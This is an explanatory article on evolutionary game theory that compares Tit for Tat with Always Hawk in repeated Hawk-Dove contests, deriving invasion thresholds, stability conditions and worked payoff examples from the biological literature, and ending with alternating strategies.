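# Tit for Tat versus Always Hawk in repeated Hawk-Dove contests: when each can invade and what tournaments show

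## The Hawk-Dove game, repeated play and the two strategies

The Hawk-Dove game is a simple mathematical model of a dispute between two animals that want the same resource, such as a carcass or a patch of territory. Each animal can either fight (Hawk) or hold back and give way if the other attacks (Dove). Biologists use the model to work out how much fighting natural selection should produce, given how much the resource is worth and how much a defeat harms the loser.

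Rivals that live near each other often meet again, and an animal that remembers the last encounter can base its next move on it. An animal using Tit for Tat, the best-known rule of this kind, plays Dove at the first meeting and then copies whatever its opponent did last time. An animal using Always Hawk fights at every meeting, whatever its opponent does. A strategy here is an inherited rule of behaviour, so the animals need not reason about it, and a rule becomes more common if the animals that follow it leave more offspring. We can work out whether a few Tit for Tat players can spread among Always Hawk players, or the other way round, by adding up the payoffs.

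The Hawk-Dove game goes back to Maynard Smith and Price (1973), who asked in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* why fights between members of one species so rarely end in serious injury. A common answer was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price argued that it also benefits the individual animal. Their paper reports a computer simulation of more elaborate fighters, and the two-move game came later, as Leimar and McNamara observed in *Game theory in biology* (2023). Tit for Tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a close relative of Hawk-Dove. Tit for Tat won both. In *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, Axelrod (1981) added theorems on when a population of Tit for Tat players can hold out against other strategies.

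### Payoffs in a single round

Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing a fight, both in the same units (in biology, expected offspring). Two Hawks fight until one wins. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole resource and the Dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two Doves share the resource and get V/2 each. The table gives the payoff to the animal whose move is listed on the left.

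| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Assuming equal strength is a big simplification. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, drop this assumption and let one animal be more likely to win every fight, with separate costs for winning and losing. Other versions give each Dove less than V/2 when two Doves meet, because they waste time threatening each other. The plain table is enough to compare Tit for Tat with Always Hawk.

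Much of the literature on repeated games uses letters for the same four payoffs. The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the peaceful move is called "cooperate" and the aggressive one "defect".

| Letter | Name | Who gets it | Hawk-Dove value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | temptation | a Hawk that meets a Dove | V |
| R | reward | each of two Doves | V/2 |
| P | punishment | each of two Hawks | (V − C)/2 |
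| S | sucker's payoff | a Dove that meets a Hawk | 0 |

### Cheap fights and costly fights

Whatever the cost of fighting, V is more than V/2, V/2 is more than 0, and two Doves do better than two Hawks. Only the choice between fighting a Hawk, for (V − C)/2, and yielding to it, for 0, depends on the cost. The better choice is determined by the cost ratio, C divided by V.

Suppose first that C is less than V, so the ratio is below 1. If V is 4 and C is 2, two Hawks get 1 each, and the four payoffs in descending order are 4, 2, 1 and 0. Hawk is now the better move against either opponent: it earns 4 instead of 2 against a Dove, and 1 instead of 0 against a Hawk. Yet two animals that both play Hawk get 1 each, when they would get 2 each if both played Dove. This ranking, T > R > P > S, defines the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor offers two prisoners a deal that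 makes confessing better for each, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent.

If C rises to 10 and V stays at 4, the ratio C/V is 2.5 and two Hawks can expect −3 each. Hawk is still the better move against a Dove, but against a Hawk it is better to yield and take 0. The payoffs now rank T > R > S > P, as in Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Hall and colleagues call this game Snowdrift to avoid confusion with the bird. An animal that answers Hawk with Hawk is therefore making its best available move when C is below V, but hurting itself in that round when C is above V.

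At a ratio of exactly 1, fighting a Hawk and yielding to it both bring 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls such borderline cases, in which the aggressive move is never worse and sometimes better, "weak" Prisoner's Dilemmas. Hall and colleagues leave this case aside because the cost should hardly ever match the value exactly in nature.

Even when fights do little enough harm to make Hawk-Dove a Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an unusual one. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is usually defined so that two players do better by cooperating in every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. In Hawk-Dove the two arrangements give the same average payoff, because an animal that gets V in one round and 0 in the next averages V/2 a round, which is what each Dove gets by sharing.

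### The one-round mixture when fights are costly

When fights are costly, the better move is the one that fewer opponents are making. A Hawk does very well in a population of almost all Doves, and a Dove does better than a Hawk among Hawks. So the population should settle at the mix where the two moves earn the same.

Let p be the share of Hawks, and let animals meet at random for a single round. A Hawk then expects p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove expects (1 − p)V/2. Setting the two equal and cancelling leaves

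p = V/C.

With V at 4 and C at 10, the population is stable at 40% Hawks. A Hawk then meets another Hawk in 40% of its contests and a Dove in 60%, for an average payoff of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. A Dove averages 0.6 × 2, also 1.2. If the share of Hawks rises to 50%, Hawks average 0.5 and Doves 1, so the share of Doves grows. If the share of Hawks drops to 10%, Hawks average 3.3 and Doves 1.8, so the share of Hawks grows again.

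A fight needs two Hawks, so fights make up p² of all meetings, here 16%. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, predicts more generally that fights make up V²/C² of meetings when C is greater than V, and that every meeting is a fight otherwise. Selection does not produce the best outcome for everyone, since the mixture yields an average of 1.2 and a population of Doves would average 2.

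The formula fits two different populations. In one, 40% of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. In the other, every animal plays Hawk with a probability of 40%. The average payoffs are identical, but a biologist watching individual animals would see them switch between Hawk and Dove only in the second population.

### Repeated play

From here on, a *round* is one Hawk-Dove encounter and a *contest* is the whole series of rounds between the same two players. After each round there is a chance w, the continuation probability, that the two will meet for another. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

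1 + w + w² + w³ + … = 1/(1 − w).

A contest lasts two rounds on average when w is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. If w is 0.9 and two animals share a resource worth 4 in every round, each can expect a total payoff of 2 × 10 = 20. Some authors, including Hall and colleagues, instead let the contest go on without end and count each round's payoff for a little less than the one before, which gives the same arithmetic.

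Why not simply fix the number of rounds? The trouble is that players who know which round is the last have no future to protect when they get there. If fights are cheap, both should play Hawk in that round. Nothing they do in the round before can then change what happens in the last one, so both should play Hawk there too, and the reasoning runs back to the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. With a constant w no round is ever known to be the last, and the argument cannot begin. (It has less force when fights are costly even if everyone knows the final round, because in a single round of Chicken the best move depends on what the opponent does.)

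Besides Always Hawk and Tit for Tat, it helps to have Always Dove, the strategy that never fights and yields to any Hawk. These are the first four rounds of each pairing, with H for Hawk and D for Dove:

| Pairing | Moves of the first player | Moves of the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Always Hawk and Always Hawk | H H H H | H H H H |
| Always Hawk and Tit for Tat | H H H H | D H H H |
| Always Hawk and Always Dove | H H H H | D D D D |
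| Tit for Tat and Tit for Tat | D D D D | D D D D |
| Tit for Tat and Always Dove | D D D D | D D D D |
| Always Dove and Always Dove | D D D D | D D D D |

A Tit for Tat player gives way to Always Hawk in the first round and fights it in every later round. Among peaceful opponents, a Tit for Tat player behaves just like an Always Dove player, because no one ever plays Hawk against it.

### Invasion and stability

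Imagine a large population in which everyone uses one strategy, the resident strategy, and a very few newcomers arrive with another. The newcomers are so rare that practically everyone, resident or newcomer, meets only residents. So the comparison that matters is between what a newcomer earns against a resident and what a resident earns against another resident. Write E(A, B) for the expected payoff to strategy A in a contest with strategy B. A newcomer N *invades* a resident R if

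E(N, R) > E(R, R).

A newcomer can beat every resident it meets and still fail to invade if residents earn more from each other than the newcomer earns from them.

Axelrod calls a strategy *collectively stable* if no other strategy can invade it in this sense. This means that E(R, R) is at least as large as E(N, R) for every possible N.

An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, has to pass a harder test. For every rival N, one of two things must hold:

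- E(R, R) > E(N, R), so that the rival does strictly worse against residents; or
- E(R, R) = E(N, R), and in addition E(R, N) > E(N, N).

The second clause covers a rival that earns as much as the residents while it is rare. Selection does not remove such a rival, and its numbers may grow by chance. Once the rival is common enough to meet itself, an ESS must earn more against it than it earns against itself. Kuhn (2025) compares the ESS condition with collective stability in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*. Every ESS is collectively stable, but a collectively stable strategy need not be an ESS.

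The one-round game illustrates each definition. In a population of Doves, each Dove earns V/2 and a lone Hawk earns V, so Hawk invades Dove whatever the value of C. In a population of Hawks, each Hawk earns (V − C)/2 and a lone Dove earns 0. If C < V, the Dove does strictly worse, so Hawk is both collectively stable and an ESS. If C > V, the Dove invades. If C = V, the Dove ties with the Hawks, so Hawk is collectively stable. Hawk is also an ESS in this case, by the second clause of the definition, because a Hawk earns V against a Dove while a Dove earns only V/2 against another Dove.

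The V/C mixture depends on that clause entirely. When every resident plays Hawk with probability V/C, Hawk and Dove earn the same, and so does any blend of the two, which means that every conceivable newcomer ties. The textbook note *The Hawk–Dove Game* takes up the case where residents play Hawk half the time. The calculation is no harder in general. Against a newcomer that plays Hawk with probability q, a resident earns more than the newcomer would earn against its own kind, and the difference is

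C(V/C − q)²/2.

This is positive for every q except V/C, so the mixture is an ESS. In the example with V at 4 and C at 10, once pure Hawks are common enough to meet each other, each gets −3 from such a meeting, while a resident that meets a pure Hawk gets −1.2. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that a mixed ESS is the likely outcome in symmetric contests generally, meaning those where nothing such as size or ownership tells the two animals apart.

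The difference between the two definitions matters in repeated play. An Always Dove player in a population of Tit for Tat plays Dove throughout, as does everyone it meets, so it earns what the residents earn. The second clause of the ESS definition does not break the tie, because Tit for Tat does no better against Always Dove than Always Dove does against itself. Tit for Tat therefore cannot be an ESS if Always Dove is among the possible rivals, although it may still be collectively stable. The shares of the two strategies change by chance, without selection favoring either, which biologists call neutral drift.

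Always Hawk has the same weakness. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which is Tit for Tat with Hawk as its first move, fights in every round against Always Hawk and against itself, so in a population of Always Hawk it behaves exactly as the residents do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for any strategy in a repeated game there is another that behaves identically towards it and towards itself, and differs only in situations that never come up. If all strategies are possible, none is an ESS. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion but uses a different condition for stability, requiring that a rival which ties with the residents do no better than them against any third strategy.

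The usual solution is to test whether a strategy is stable against a definite list of rivals. Hall and colleagues do this in their simulations, playing every strategy on the list against every other and looking for ESSs in the resulting payoff table. If the list contains only Always Hawk and Tit for Tat, ties occur only at particular values of the cost ratio or of w, and everywhere else a collectively stable strategy is also an ESS.

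## When Always Hawk and Tit for Tat can invade each other

Geritz set this question as an exercise for a course in Helsinki in 2016. It compares Always Hawk with Retaliator, which follows the same rule as Tit for Tat. Students work out what each strategy earns against itself and against the other, find every ESS, and explain how the result depends on the chance of another round. They treat low-cost and high-cost fights separately because the answers are quite different.

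### The four contest payoffs

Two Always Hawk players fight in every round. Let E be what each of them expects from the whole contest. The first round brings (V − C)/2. With probability w there is a second round, and a pair that reaches it has the same prospects as at the start, since the chance of going on never changes. So

E = (V − C)/2 + wE,

and solving for E gives (V − C)/[2(1 − w)]. The 2013 model solutions for the course by Geritz use this shortcut, with R for the value of the resource and δ for the continuation probability. It amounts to multiplying the payoff from one round by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − w). Two Tit for Tat players share the resource in every round, so each expects V/2 times the same number, or V/[2(1 − w)].

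When Always Hawk meets Tit for Tat, Always Hawk gets V in the first round and Tit for Tat gets 0. They fight in every round after that. The contest reaches a second round with probability w, and from then on each player's expected payoff is the same as in a contest between two Always Hawk players. The table gives the expected payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against Always Hawk | Against Tit for Tat |
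|---|---|---|
| **Always Hawk** | (V − C)/[2(1 − w)] | V + w(V − C)/[2(1 − w)] |
| **Tit for Tat** | w(V − C)/[2(1 − w)] | V/[2(1 − w)] |

On average, an Always Hawk player finishes exactly V ahead of a Tit for Tat player, however many rounds they play, because their average payoffs are equal in every round after the first. So Tit for Tat can spread only if Always Hawk players do badly enough against each other or Tit for Tat players do well enough among themselves.

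### A lone Tit for Tat player among Always Hawk players

A lone Tit for Tat player invades if it earns more from Always Hawk players than they earn from each other. The difference between the two payoffs is

w(V − C)/[2(1 − w)] − (V − C)/[2(1 − w)] = (C − V)/2.

This does not depend on w, and it is positive whenever C is greater than V. The newcomer's contests differ from the residents' only in the first round, when the newcomer yields instead of fighting. If a fight does more harm than good on average, skipping one is a gain however long the contest lasts.

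If V = 2 and C = 4, each Hawk loses an average of 1 per fight. In contests that average ten rounds, the Always Hawk residents expect −10 each and a lone Tit for Tat player expects −9. In contests that average a hundred rounds, they expect −100 and −99. This one-point advantage is enough for Tit for Tat to spread, though an Always Dove player would do far better by avoiding every fight.

With V = 2 and C = 1, the average fight is worth 0.5 to each Hawk, and a lone Tit for Tat player earns 0.5 less than the residents because it misses one fight. In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Brembs (1996) notes the similar result that a population of unconditional defectors resists any single cooperating mutant. In Hawk-Dove, this is true only when C is less than V.

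If C equals V, a Tit for Tat newcomer ties with the Always Hawk residents, so the second clause of the ESS definition determines whether Always Hawk is an ESS. It is one if it earns more against Tit for Tat than Tit for Tat earns against itself, which happens when w is below 1/2. When w is above 1/2, Tit for Tat gains once chance has produced a few Tit for Tat players that meet each other. Geritz mostly leaves such ties aside in the model solutions. Those solutions also show that when V is greater than C, Always Hawk is still an ESS if Always Dove is added to the list of rivals.

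### A lone Always Hawk player among Tit for Tat players

Now let Tit for Tat be the resident strategy. An Always Hawk newcomer gets V in the first round, when a resident would get V/2, so it gains V/2. In each later round it has to fight an opponent that is now playing Hawk, and expects (V − C)/2 where a resident would get V/2, so it loses C/2. The expected number of later rounds is 1/(1 − w) − 1, or w/(1 − w). Always Hawk therefore invades if

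V/2 > (C/2) × w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to

w < V/(V + C).

Always Hawk invades Tit for Tat when the expected number of rounds after the first is less than V/C. The table shows the value of w above which Always Hawk cannot invade, and the average length of a contest at that value.

| Cost ratio C/V | Threshold for w | Average rounds at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
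| 2 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1.1 |

The more a fight costs relative to the value of the resource, the less repetition Tit for Tat needs to keep Always Hawk out. When losing a fight costs ten times what the resource is worth, a 10% chance of meeting again is enough. If the resource is worth ten times the cost, the contest has to average eleven rounds, because each round of retaliation reduces Always Hawk's payoff only slightly.

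The same threshold applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Brembs writes it as (T − R)/(T − P). Substituting V for T, V/2 for R and (V − C)/2 for P gives V/(V + C). The two games differ only in whether the sucker's payoff S ranks below or above P, and S does not appear in the formula, so the formula is the same whether C is below or above V. Brembs also gives a second threshold, for a rival that alternates between the two moves.

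The rule also works for contests of a fixed length. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, study a large population in which every pair plays exactly m rounds. They have in mind cases such as birds that migrate in the same flock, or students who share a project for one semester. In their model Always Hawk can invade Tit for Tat only if R is less than [T + (m − 1)P]/m. With Hawk-Dove payoffs this becomes

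(m − 1)C < V,

so once again the number of later rounds must be less than V/C. (Neither strategy counts rounds, so neither can take advantage of knowing which is the last.) Ramazi and Cao consider only costly fights, and when C is greater than V the inequality fails as soon as there is a single later round. If fights are costly, then, a guaranteed second meeting is enough to protect Tit for Tat from Always Hawk. Always Hawk can get in only if a second meeting is uncertain, and in fact less likely than not, since V/(V + C) is below 1/2.

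### The four outcomes

Whether Tit for Tat can invade depends only on the cost, while whether Always Hawk can invade depends on both the cost and w. There are four possible outcomes. In the examples below, V is 2, and the first strategy named in each column heading receives the payoff.

| C | w | Always Hawk against itself | Always Hawk against Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat against Always Hawk | Tit for Tat against itself | Outcome |
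|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10 | each resists the other |
| 4 | 0.9 | −10 | −7 | −9 | 10 | Tit for Tat takes over |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 | the two coexist |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 2.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 | Always Hawk takes over |

**Mild fights, long contests (C = 1, w = 0.9).** Among Always Hawk players, a resident earns 5 and a lone Tit for Tat player 4.5. Among Tit for Tat players, a resident earns 10 and a lone Always Hawk player 6.5. Neither strategy can invade the other, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. If animals meet at random and a share y of them play Tit for Tat, each Tit for Tat player expects 4.5(1 − y) + 10y and each Always Hawk player expects 5(1 − y) + 6.5y. Tit for Tat does better when y is above 1/8, so it spreads from any share above 12.5% and dies out from any share below that. A population that starts with 10% Tit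 for Tat players will end up all Always Hawk, with each animal earning 5 instead of the 10 it would earn if all played Tit for Tat.

This qualifies Brembs's remark that Tit for Tat can increase in a population of mostly defectors once w is high enough. In the example, Tit for Tat can increase when 85% of the other players are Always Hawk, but not when 95% are, unless Tit for Tat players meet each other more often than they would by chance.

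**When fights are costly and contests are long (C = 4, w = 0.9)**, a lone Tit for Tat player in an Always Hawk population earns −9, while the Always Hawk players earn −10. Tit for Tat's advantage grows as it spreads. When almost everyone plays it, Tit for Tat players earn 10 and the few remaining Always Hawk players earn −7. Selection favors Tit for Tat at every stage, so it takes over from any starting share.

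**Costly fights, short contests (C = 4, w = 0.2).** Four contests in five now end after one round, so a Tit for Tat player usually has no chance to retaliate against Always Hawk. Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. An Always Hawk player earns 1.75 among Tit for Tat players, who earn 1.25 from each other. A Tit for Tat player loses only 0.25 among Always Hawk players, who lose 1.25 against each other. The population settles at one third Always Hawk and two thirds Tit for Tat, where both earn 0.75 a contest.

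In the one-round game with the same V and C, half the animals would play Hawk. Even this small chance of meeting again reduces fights from 25% of meetings in the one-round game to 20% of rounds in the repeated one, and raises the average payoff per round from 0.5 to 0.6.

**Mild fights, short contests (C = 1, w = 0.2).** Against an Always Hawk player, Always Hawk earns 0.625 and Tit for Tat earns 0.125. Against a Tit for Tat player, Always Hawk earns 2.125 and Tit for Tat earns 1.25. Always Hawk therefore takes over from any starting share. Each animal then earns 0.625 per contest, compared with 1.25 if they all played Tit for Tat.

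### The balance point

The 12.5% and the one third both come from a single formula. Let x be the share of Always Hawk players. On average, an Always Hawk player earns more than a Tit for Tat player by

x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)[V − w(V + C)]/[2(1 − w)].

The first term is what Always Hawk gains or loses by fighting other Always Hawk players in the first round, and the second is what it gains or loses by exploiting Tit for Tat players and then facing their retaliation. The two strategies earn the same when the whole expression is zero. Multiplying by 2(1 − w) and collecting the terms in x gives

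x = [V − w(V + C)]/[C(1 − 2w)].

When w = 0, the formula reduces to V/C, the share of Hawks in the one-round game, as expected. With C = 4 and w = 0.2, it gives 0.8/2.4, or one third Always Hawk. With C = 1 and w = 0.9, it gives −0.7/−0.8, or 87.5% Always Hawk and 12.5% Tit for Tat.

A population at the balance point stays there unless disturbed, but what happens after a disturbance depends on the case. Ramazi and Cao use the standard model of such changes, the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the population average.

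- If C is greater than V and w is below V/(V + C), the balance point is a stable mixture. Extra Always Hawk players meet each other more often and earn less than Tit for Tat players, so their share falls back.
- If C is less than V and w is above V/(V + C), it is a tipping point. Extra Always Hawk players leave fewer Tit for Tat pairs to enjoy long peaceful contests, so Always Hawk pulls further ahead.

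In the other two cases one strategy does better at every mix, and the formula gives a share below 0 or above 1, except when w is exactly 1/2. The denominator is then zero, so the formula gives no answer. Always Hawk's advantage at that value of w is (V − C)/2 at every mix, so Always Hawk wins if V is greater than C and Tit for Tat wins if V is less than C.

Both kinds of balance point move quickly as w changes. With C = 4, Always Hawk makes up 50% of the population when w is 0, 44% when it is 0.1, 33% when it is 0.2 and 12.5% when it is 0.3, and it disappears when w reaches one third. With C = 1, Tit for Tat needs a starting share of 75% when w is 0.7, 33% when it is 0.8, 12.5% when it is 0.9 and about 1% when it is 0.99.

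### How a cluster can invade when fights are cheap

When fights do little harm and everyone plays Always Hawk, Tit for Tat might still reach 12.5% by luck if the population is small. Axelrod proved that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small cluster of newcomers can get established without relying on luck if they meet each other more often than they would under random pairing. Animals might cluster because offspring inherit the rule from their parents and settle close to where they were born.

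Suppose that Tit for Tat players are still very rare in the population as a whole, but that a share p of each one's contests are with other Tit for Tat players. Always Hawk players hardly ever meet a Tit for Tat player, so they earn what they always earned. In the first example a Tit for Tat player expects 10p + 4.5(1 − p), and this has to exceed 5. It does so when p is above 1/11, or 9.1%. In general, Tit for Tat invades when

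p > (V − C)(1 − w)/[V − w(V − C)].

The numerator reflects what a Tit for Tat player gives up by yielding to an Always Hawk player in the first round, and the denominator reflects how much better it does against its own kind. With V = 2 and C = 1, the required share of meetings is 33% when contests average two rounds, 9.1% when they average ten, and 1% when they average a hundred. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and w = 0.9, it is just under 5%. His game is more favorable to clusters because the payoff for mutual cooperation is three times that for mutual defection, compared with twice in the Hawk-Dove example.

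The 9.1% is lower than the 12.5% needed when animals meet at random. With random meetings, if Tit for Tat players are common enough to support each other, they are also common enough for Always Hawk players to exploit. Clustering lets Tit for Tat players meet each other without giving Always Hawk players many chances to exploit them.

Clustering does not help Always Hawk invade the way it helps Tit for Tat. In a Tit for Tat population with C = 1 and w = 0.9, an Always Hawk player earns 6.5 from each resident and 5 from each of its own kind, while residents earn 10 from each other. Any average of 6.5 and 5 is below 10, so a cluster of Always Hawk players fails just as a lone one does. An established Tit for Tat population is therefore more secure against invasion than the Always Hawk population it replaced.

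Players that never retaliate can also benefit from living close together. Brembs describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players sit on the squares of a board and play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbor. Each square then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the neighbors. A lone cooperator disappears, but a block of four can establish itself. These cooperators have no memory and correspond to Always Dove. Memory makes invasion much easier. In the Hawk-Dove example with C = 1, Always Dove players can invade Always Hawk only if more than half of their contests are with each other, compared with more than 9.1% for Tit for Tat players.

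When fights are harmful enough, Tit for Tat can get started without a cluster, but such games can raise a different problem. Lipman (1986), in *Cooperation among egoists in Prisoners' Dilemma and Chicken games*, applied Axelrod's approach, with a modified treatment of clustering, to a game that includes both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. He found that the main barrier to cooperation in Chicken is that it may not be the best outcome for the players as a group, although strong forces push them towards whatever outcome is. In some versions of Chicken, for example, two players do better by taking turns at the aggressive move than by both holding back. Plain Hawk-Dove avoids this problem because taking turns gives the same average payoff as sharing.

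### Relatedness and reciprocity together

The cluster argument assumes that Tit for Tat is rare. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013) model animals that meet their own type more often than chance, however common Tit for Tat is. An animal meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. They associate r with kinship, but the animals need not be relatives.

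They also use w for the probability that an animal knows its opponent's strategy. The arithmetic is the same as for the chance of another round. If each round leads to another with probability w, then a share w of all rounds come after the first, and in those rounds a Tit for Tat player has already seen what its opponent does.

Ale and colleagues define the cost of fighting differently. In their version of Hawk-Dove, each of two fighting Hawks gets b/2 − c, where b is the value of the resource. Both Hawks incur c in every fight, whereas only the loser incurs C, so c is half of C. They find that without any relatedness Tit for Tat resists Always Hawk when w is above b/(b + 2c), which is again V/(V + C). Reading c as C would give V/(V + 2C), which is too low.

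They also analyze a Prisoner's Dilemma in which c is what a player loses by helping someone else and b is what the recipient gains. Cooperation there requires that w exceed c/b, so a larger loss makes it harder to sustain. In Hawk-Dove a larger loss makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the loss falls on those who fight.

Relatedness can replace repetition in protecting peaceful players. Without any reciprocity, according to Ale and colleagues, Always Dove resists Always Hawk when r is above b/(b + 2c), the same threshold as for w. When both are at work, their condition for Tit for Tat to resist Always Hawk simplifies to

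(1 − r)(1 − w) < C/(V + C).

The left side is the probability that a rare Always Hawk player faces a Tit for Tat player that does not yet know its opponent's strategy. Only then can Always Hawk take the resource without a fight. In one of their examples, b is 2.4 and c is 2, so V is 2.4 and C is 4. With no relatedness (r = 0), w must be above 0.375, but when r is 0.25, a w of 0.17 is enough.

When C is below V, the two strategies never coexist if animals meet at random, but Ale and colleagues find that they can if relatedness (r) is fairly high and w is low. With V = 2, C = 1 and w = 0.2, Always Hawk takes over when r is below 44%, just as it does under random meeting. Between 44% and 58%, each strategy can invade the other, and the population settles at a mixture. Above 58%, Tit for Tat takes over.

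When w rises to 0.6, which is still too low to protect Tit for Tat under random meeting, the two strategies no longer coexist. Always Hawk takes over when r is below 17%, and Tit for Tat takes over when r is above 29%. Between those values, each strategy resists the other, and the starting shares determine which one wins. For any V and C with C below V, the switch from coexistence to a tipping point happens at w = 1/2.

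Ale and colleagues conclude that reciprocity without kin selection may be stable but cannot invade a population of non-cooperators. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of Hawk-Dove when fights do little harm, but not of Hawk-Dove when fights do serious harm. In that case, by their own analysis, Always Hawk is not an ESS at any value of r or w, and a single Tit for Tat player with no relatives nearby can invade.

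## Mixed populations: which other strategies undermine Tit for Tat

If Always Hawk is the only rival, Tit for Tat is safe once w is above V/(V + C). Other rivals can match or exceed Tit for Tat's payoff in a Tit for Tat population. Always Dove can spread by chance and then let Always Hawk invade, while a player that takes turns at fighting earns more than the Tit for Tat players from the start. The examples below use V = 2 and w = 0.9 unless stated otherwise, with C = 1 for less harmful fights and C = 4 for more harmful ones.

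### Drift to Always Dove

An Always Dove player among Tit for Tat players earns 10 a contest, the same as they do, so the share of Always Dove players can rise or fall by chance. If it rises far enough, an Always Hawk player gains enough against them to make up for what it loses against Tit for Tat.

Let t be the share of the peaceful animals that play Tit for Tat, while the rest play Always Dove. A lone Always Hawk player gains V/2 compared with a resident whenever its opponent plays Dove. It loses C/2 whenever its opponent retaliates, which happens only against Tit for Tat and only after the first round. Since a share w of all rounds come after the first, retaliation occurs in a share tw of its rounds. Its average gain per round is therefore

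(1 − tw)V/2 − twC/2,

and Always Hawk invades if

t < V/[w(V + C)].

With C = 4, Always Hawk can invade once Tit for Tat falls below 37% of the peaceful population. With C = 1, the threshold is 74%, so Always Hawk can invade once Always Dove drifts to just over a quarter of that population.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, in which a strategy that cannot invade the residents at first can do so after a harmless one has spread. In their example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a w of 0.75, the same calculation gives a critical Tit for Tat share of 44%.

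What happens after Always Hawk invades depends on how damaging fights are. When they do little damage, Always Dove suffers most. It earns nothing against Always Hawk, while Tit for Tat earns 4.5, so Tit for Tat makes up a growing share of the peaceful players. If a population starts with equal numbers of Tit for Tat and Always Dove and a trace of Always Hawk, then under the replicator dynamics Always Hawk rises to about 35% of the population, runs short of Always Dove players to exploit, and dies out. The remaining population is about 95% Tit for Tat and 5% Always Dove.

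Always Hawk takes over for good only if Tit for Tat is much rarer at the start. Let x, y and z be the shares of Always Hawk, Tit for Tat and Always Dove. With C = 1, the line

7y = x + 2z

separates the populations that become peaceful from those that become all Always Hawk. If there are no Always Dove players, the line gives the tipping point of 12.5% Tit for Tat found earlier. If Always Hawk is very rare, it gives 2/9, or 22%. In general, a few Always Hawk players take over when fights are cheap if t is below V(1 − w)/(wC).

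When fights are more harmful, the effect on the peaceful animals reverses. With C = 4, a Tit for Tat player expects −9 from a contest with Always Hawk, while an Always Dove player expects 0, so Tit for Tat disappears faster than Always Dove as Always Hawk spreads. The population ends up half Always Hawk and half Always Dove, which is the V/C mixture of the one-round game. Each animal then earns 5 a contest on average, compared with 10 before the invasion.

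Tit for Tat cannot reinvade that mixture either. A lone Tit for Tat player earns 0.5 there, because half of its contests are with Always Hawk. Tit for Tat takes over from any starting share when fights are costly and Always Hawk is its only rival, but not when Always Dove is also present.

The drift is not quite neutral if mutation keeps producing a few Always Hawk players. These players give Tit for Tat a small advantage over Always Dove when fights do little harm, and Always Dove a small advantage over Tit for Tat when fights do a lot of harm. Any penalty for remembering opponents would also favor Always Dove, which doesn't need to remember them. Hirshleifer and Martinez Coll (1988), in *What Strategies Can Support the Evolutionary Emergence of Cooperation?*, found that Tit for Tat does not approach 100% of the population in the Prisoner's Dilemma, contrary to Axelrod's account, and that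 it is less robust when complex strategies carry a penalty.

### Taking turns with Tit for Tat

Always Dove needs luck to spread, but Suspicious Tit for Tat does not. It plays Hawk in the first round against a Tit for Tat player, which plays Dove. Each then copies the other, so they swap moves in every round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | H | D | H | D |
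| Tit for Tat | D | H | D | H |

The two never fight. They take turns at getting the whole resource, and the newcomer has the first turn. A player that simply alternates Hawk and Dove, whatever its opponent does, produces the same sequence. Either newcomer gets V in rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, which adds up to

V(1 + w² + w⁴ + …) = V/(1 − w²).

Two Tit for Tat players earn V/[2(1 − w)] each. The newcomer earns more, V/(1 − w²), because 1 − w² equals (1 − w)(1 + w) and 1 + w is less than 2. The difference is V/[2(1 + w)], which lies between V/4 and V/2 however long the contest is. With V = 2 and w = 0.9, the newcomer earns 10.53, its Tit for Tat opponent 9.47, and two Tit for Tat players 10 each.

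The advantage comes from the chance that the contest will end. A player that takes V now and gives it up in the next round gains V/2 for certain and loses V/2 only if there is a next round. Raising w reduces the expected gain from each exchange, but the gain stays positive for any w below 1.

Suspicious Tit for Tat players do badly against each other, though. Both open with Hawk and both copy it, so they fight until the contest ends. With C = 1 each earns 5, and with C = 4 each loses 10. They can therefore prosper only while they are rare. Setting the average payoffs of the two strategies equal gives the share of Suspicious Tit for Tat at which the population settles:

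V(1 − w)/[C(1 + w)].

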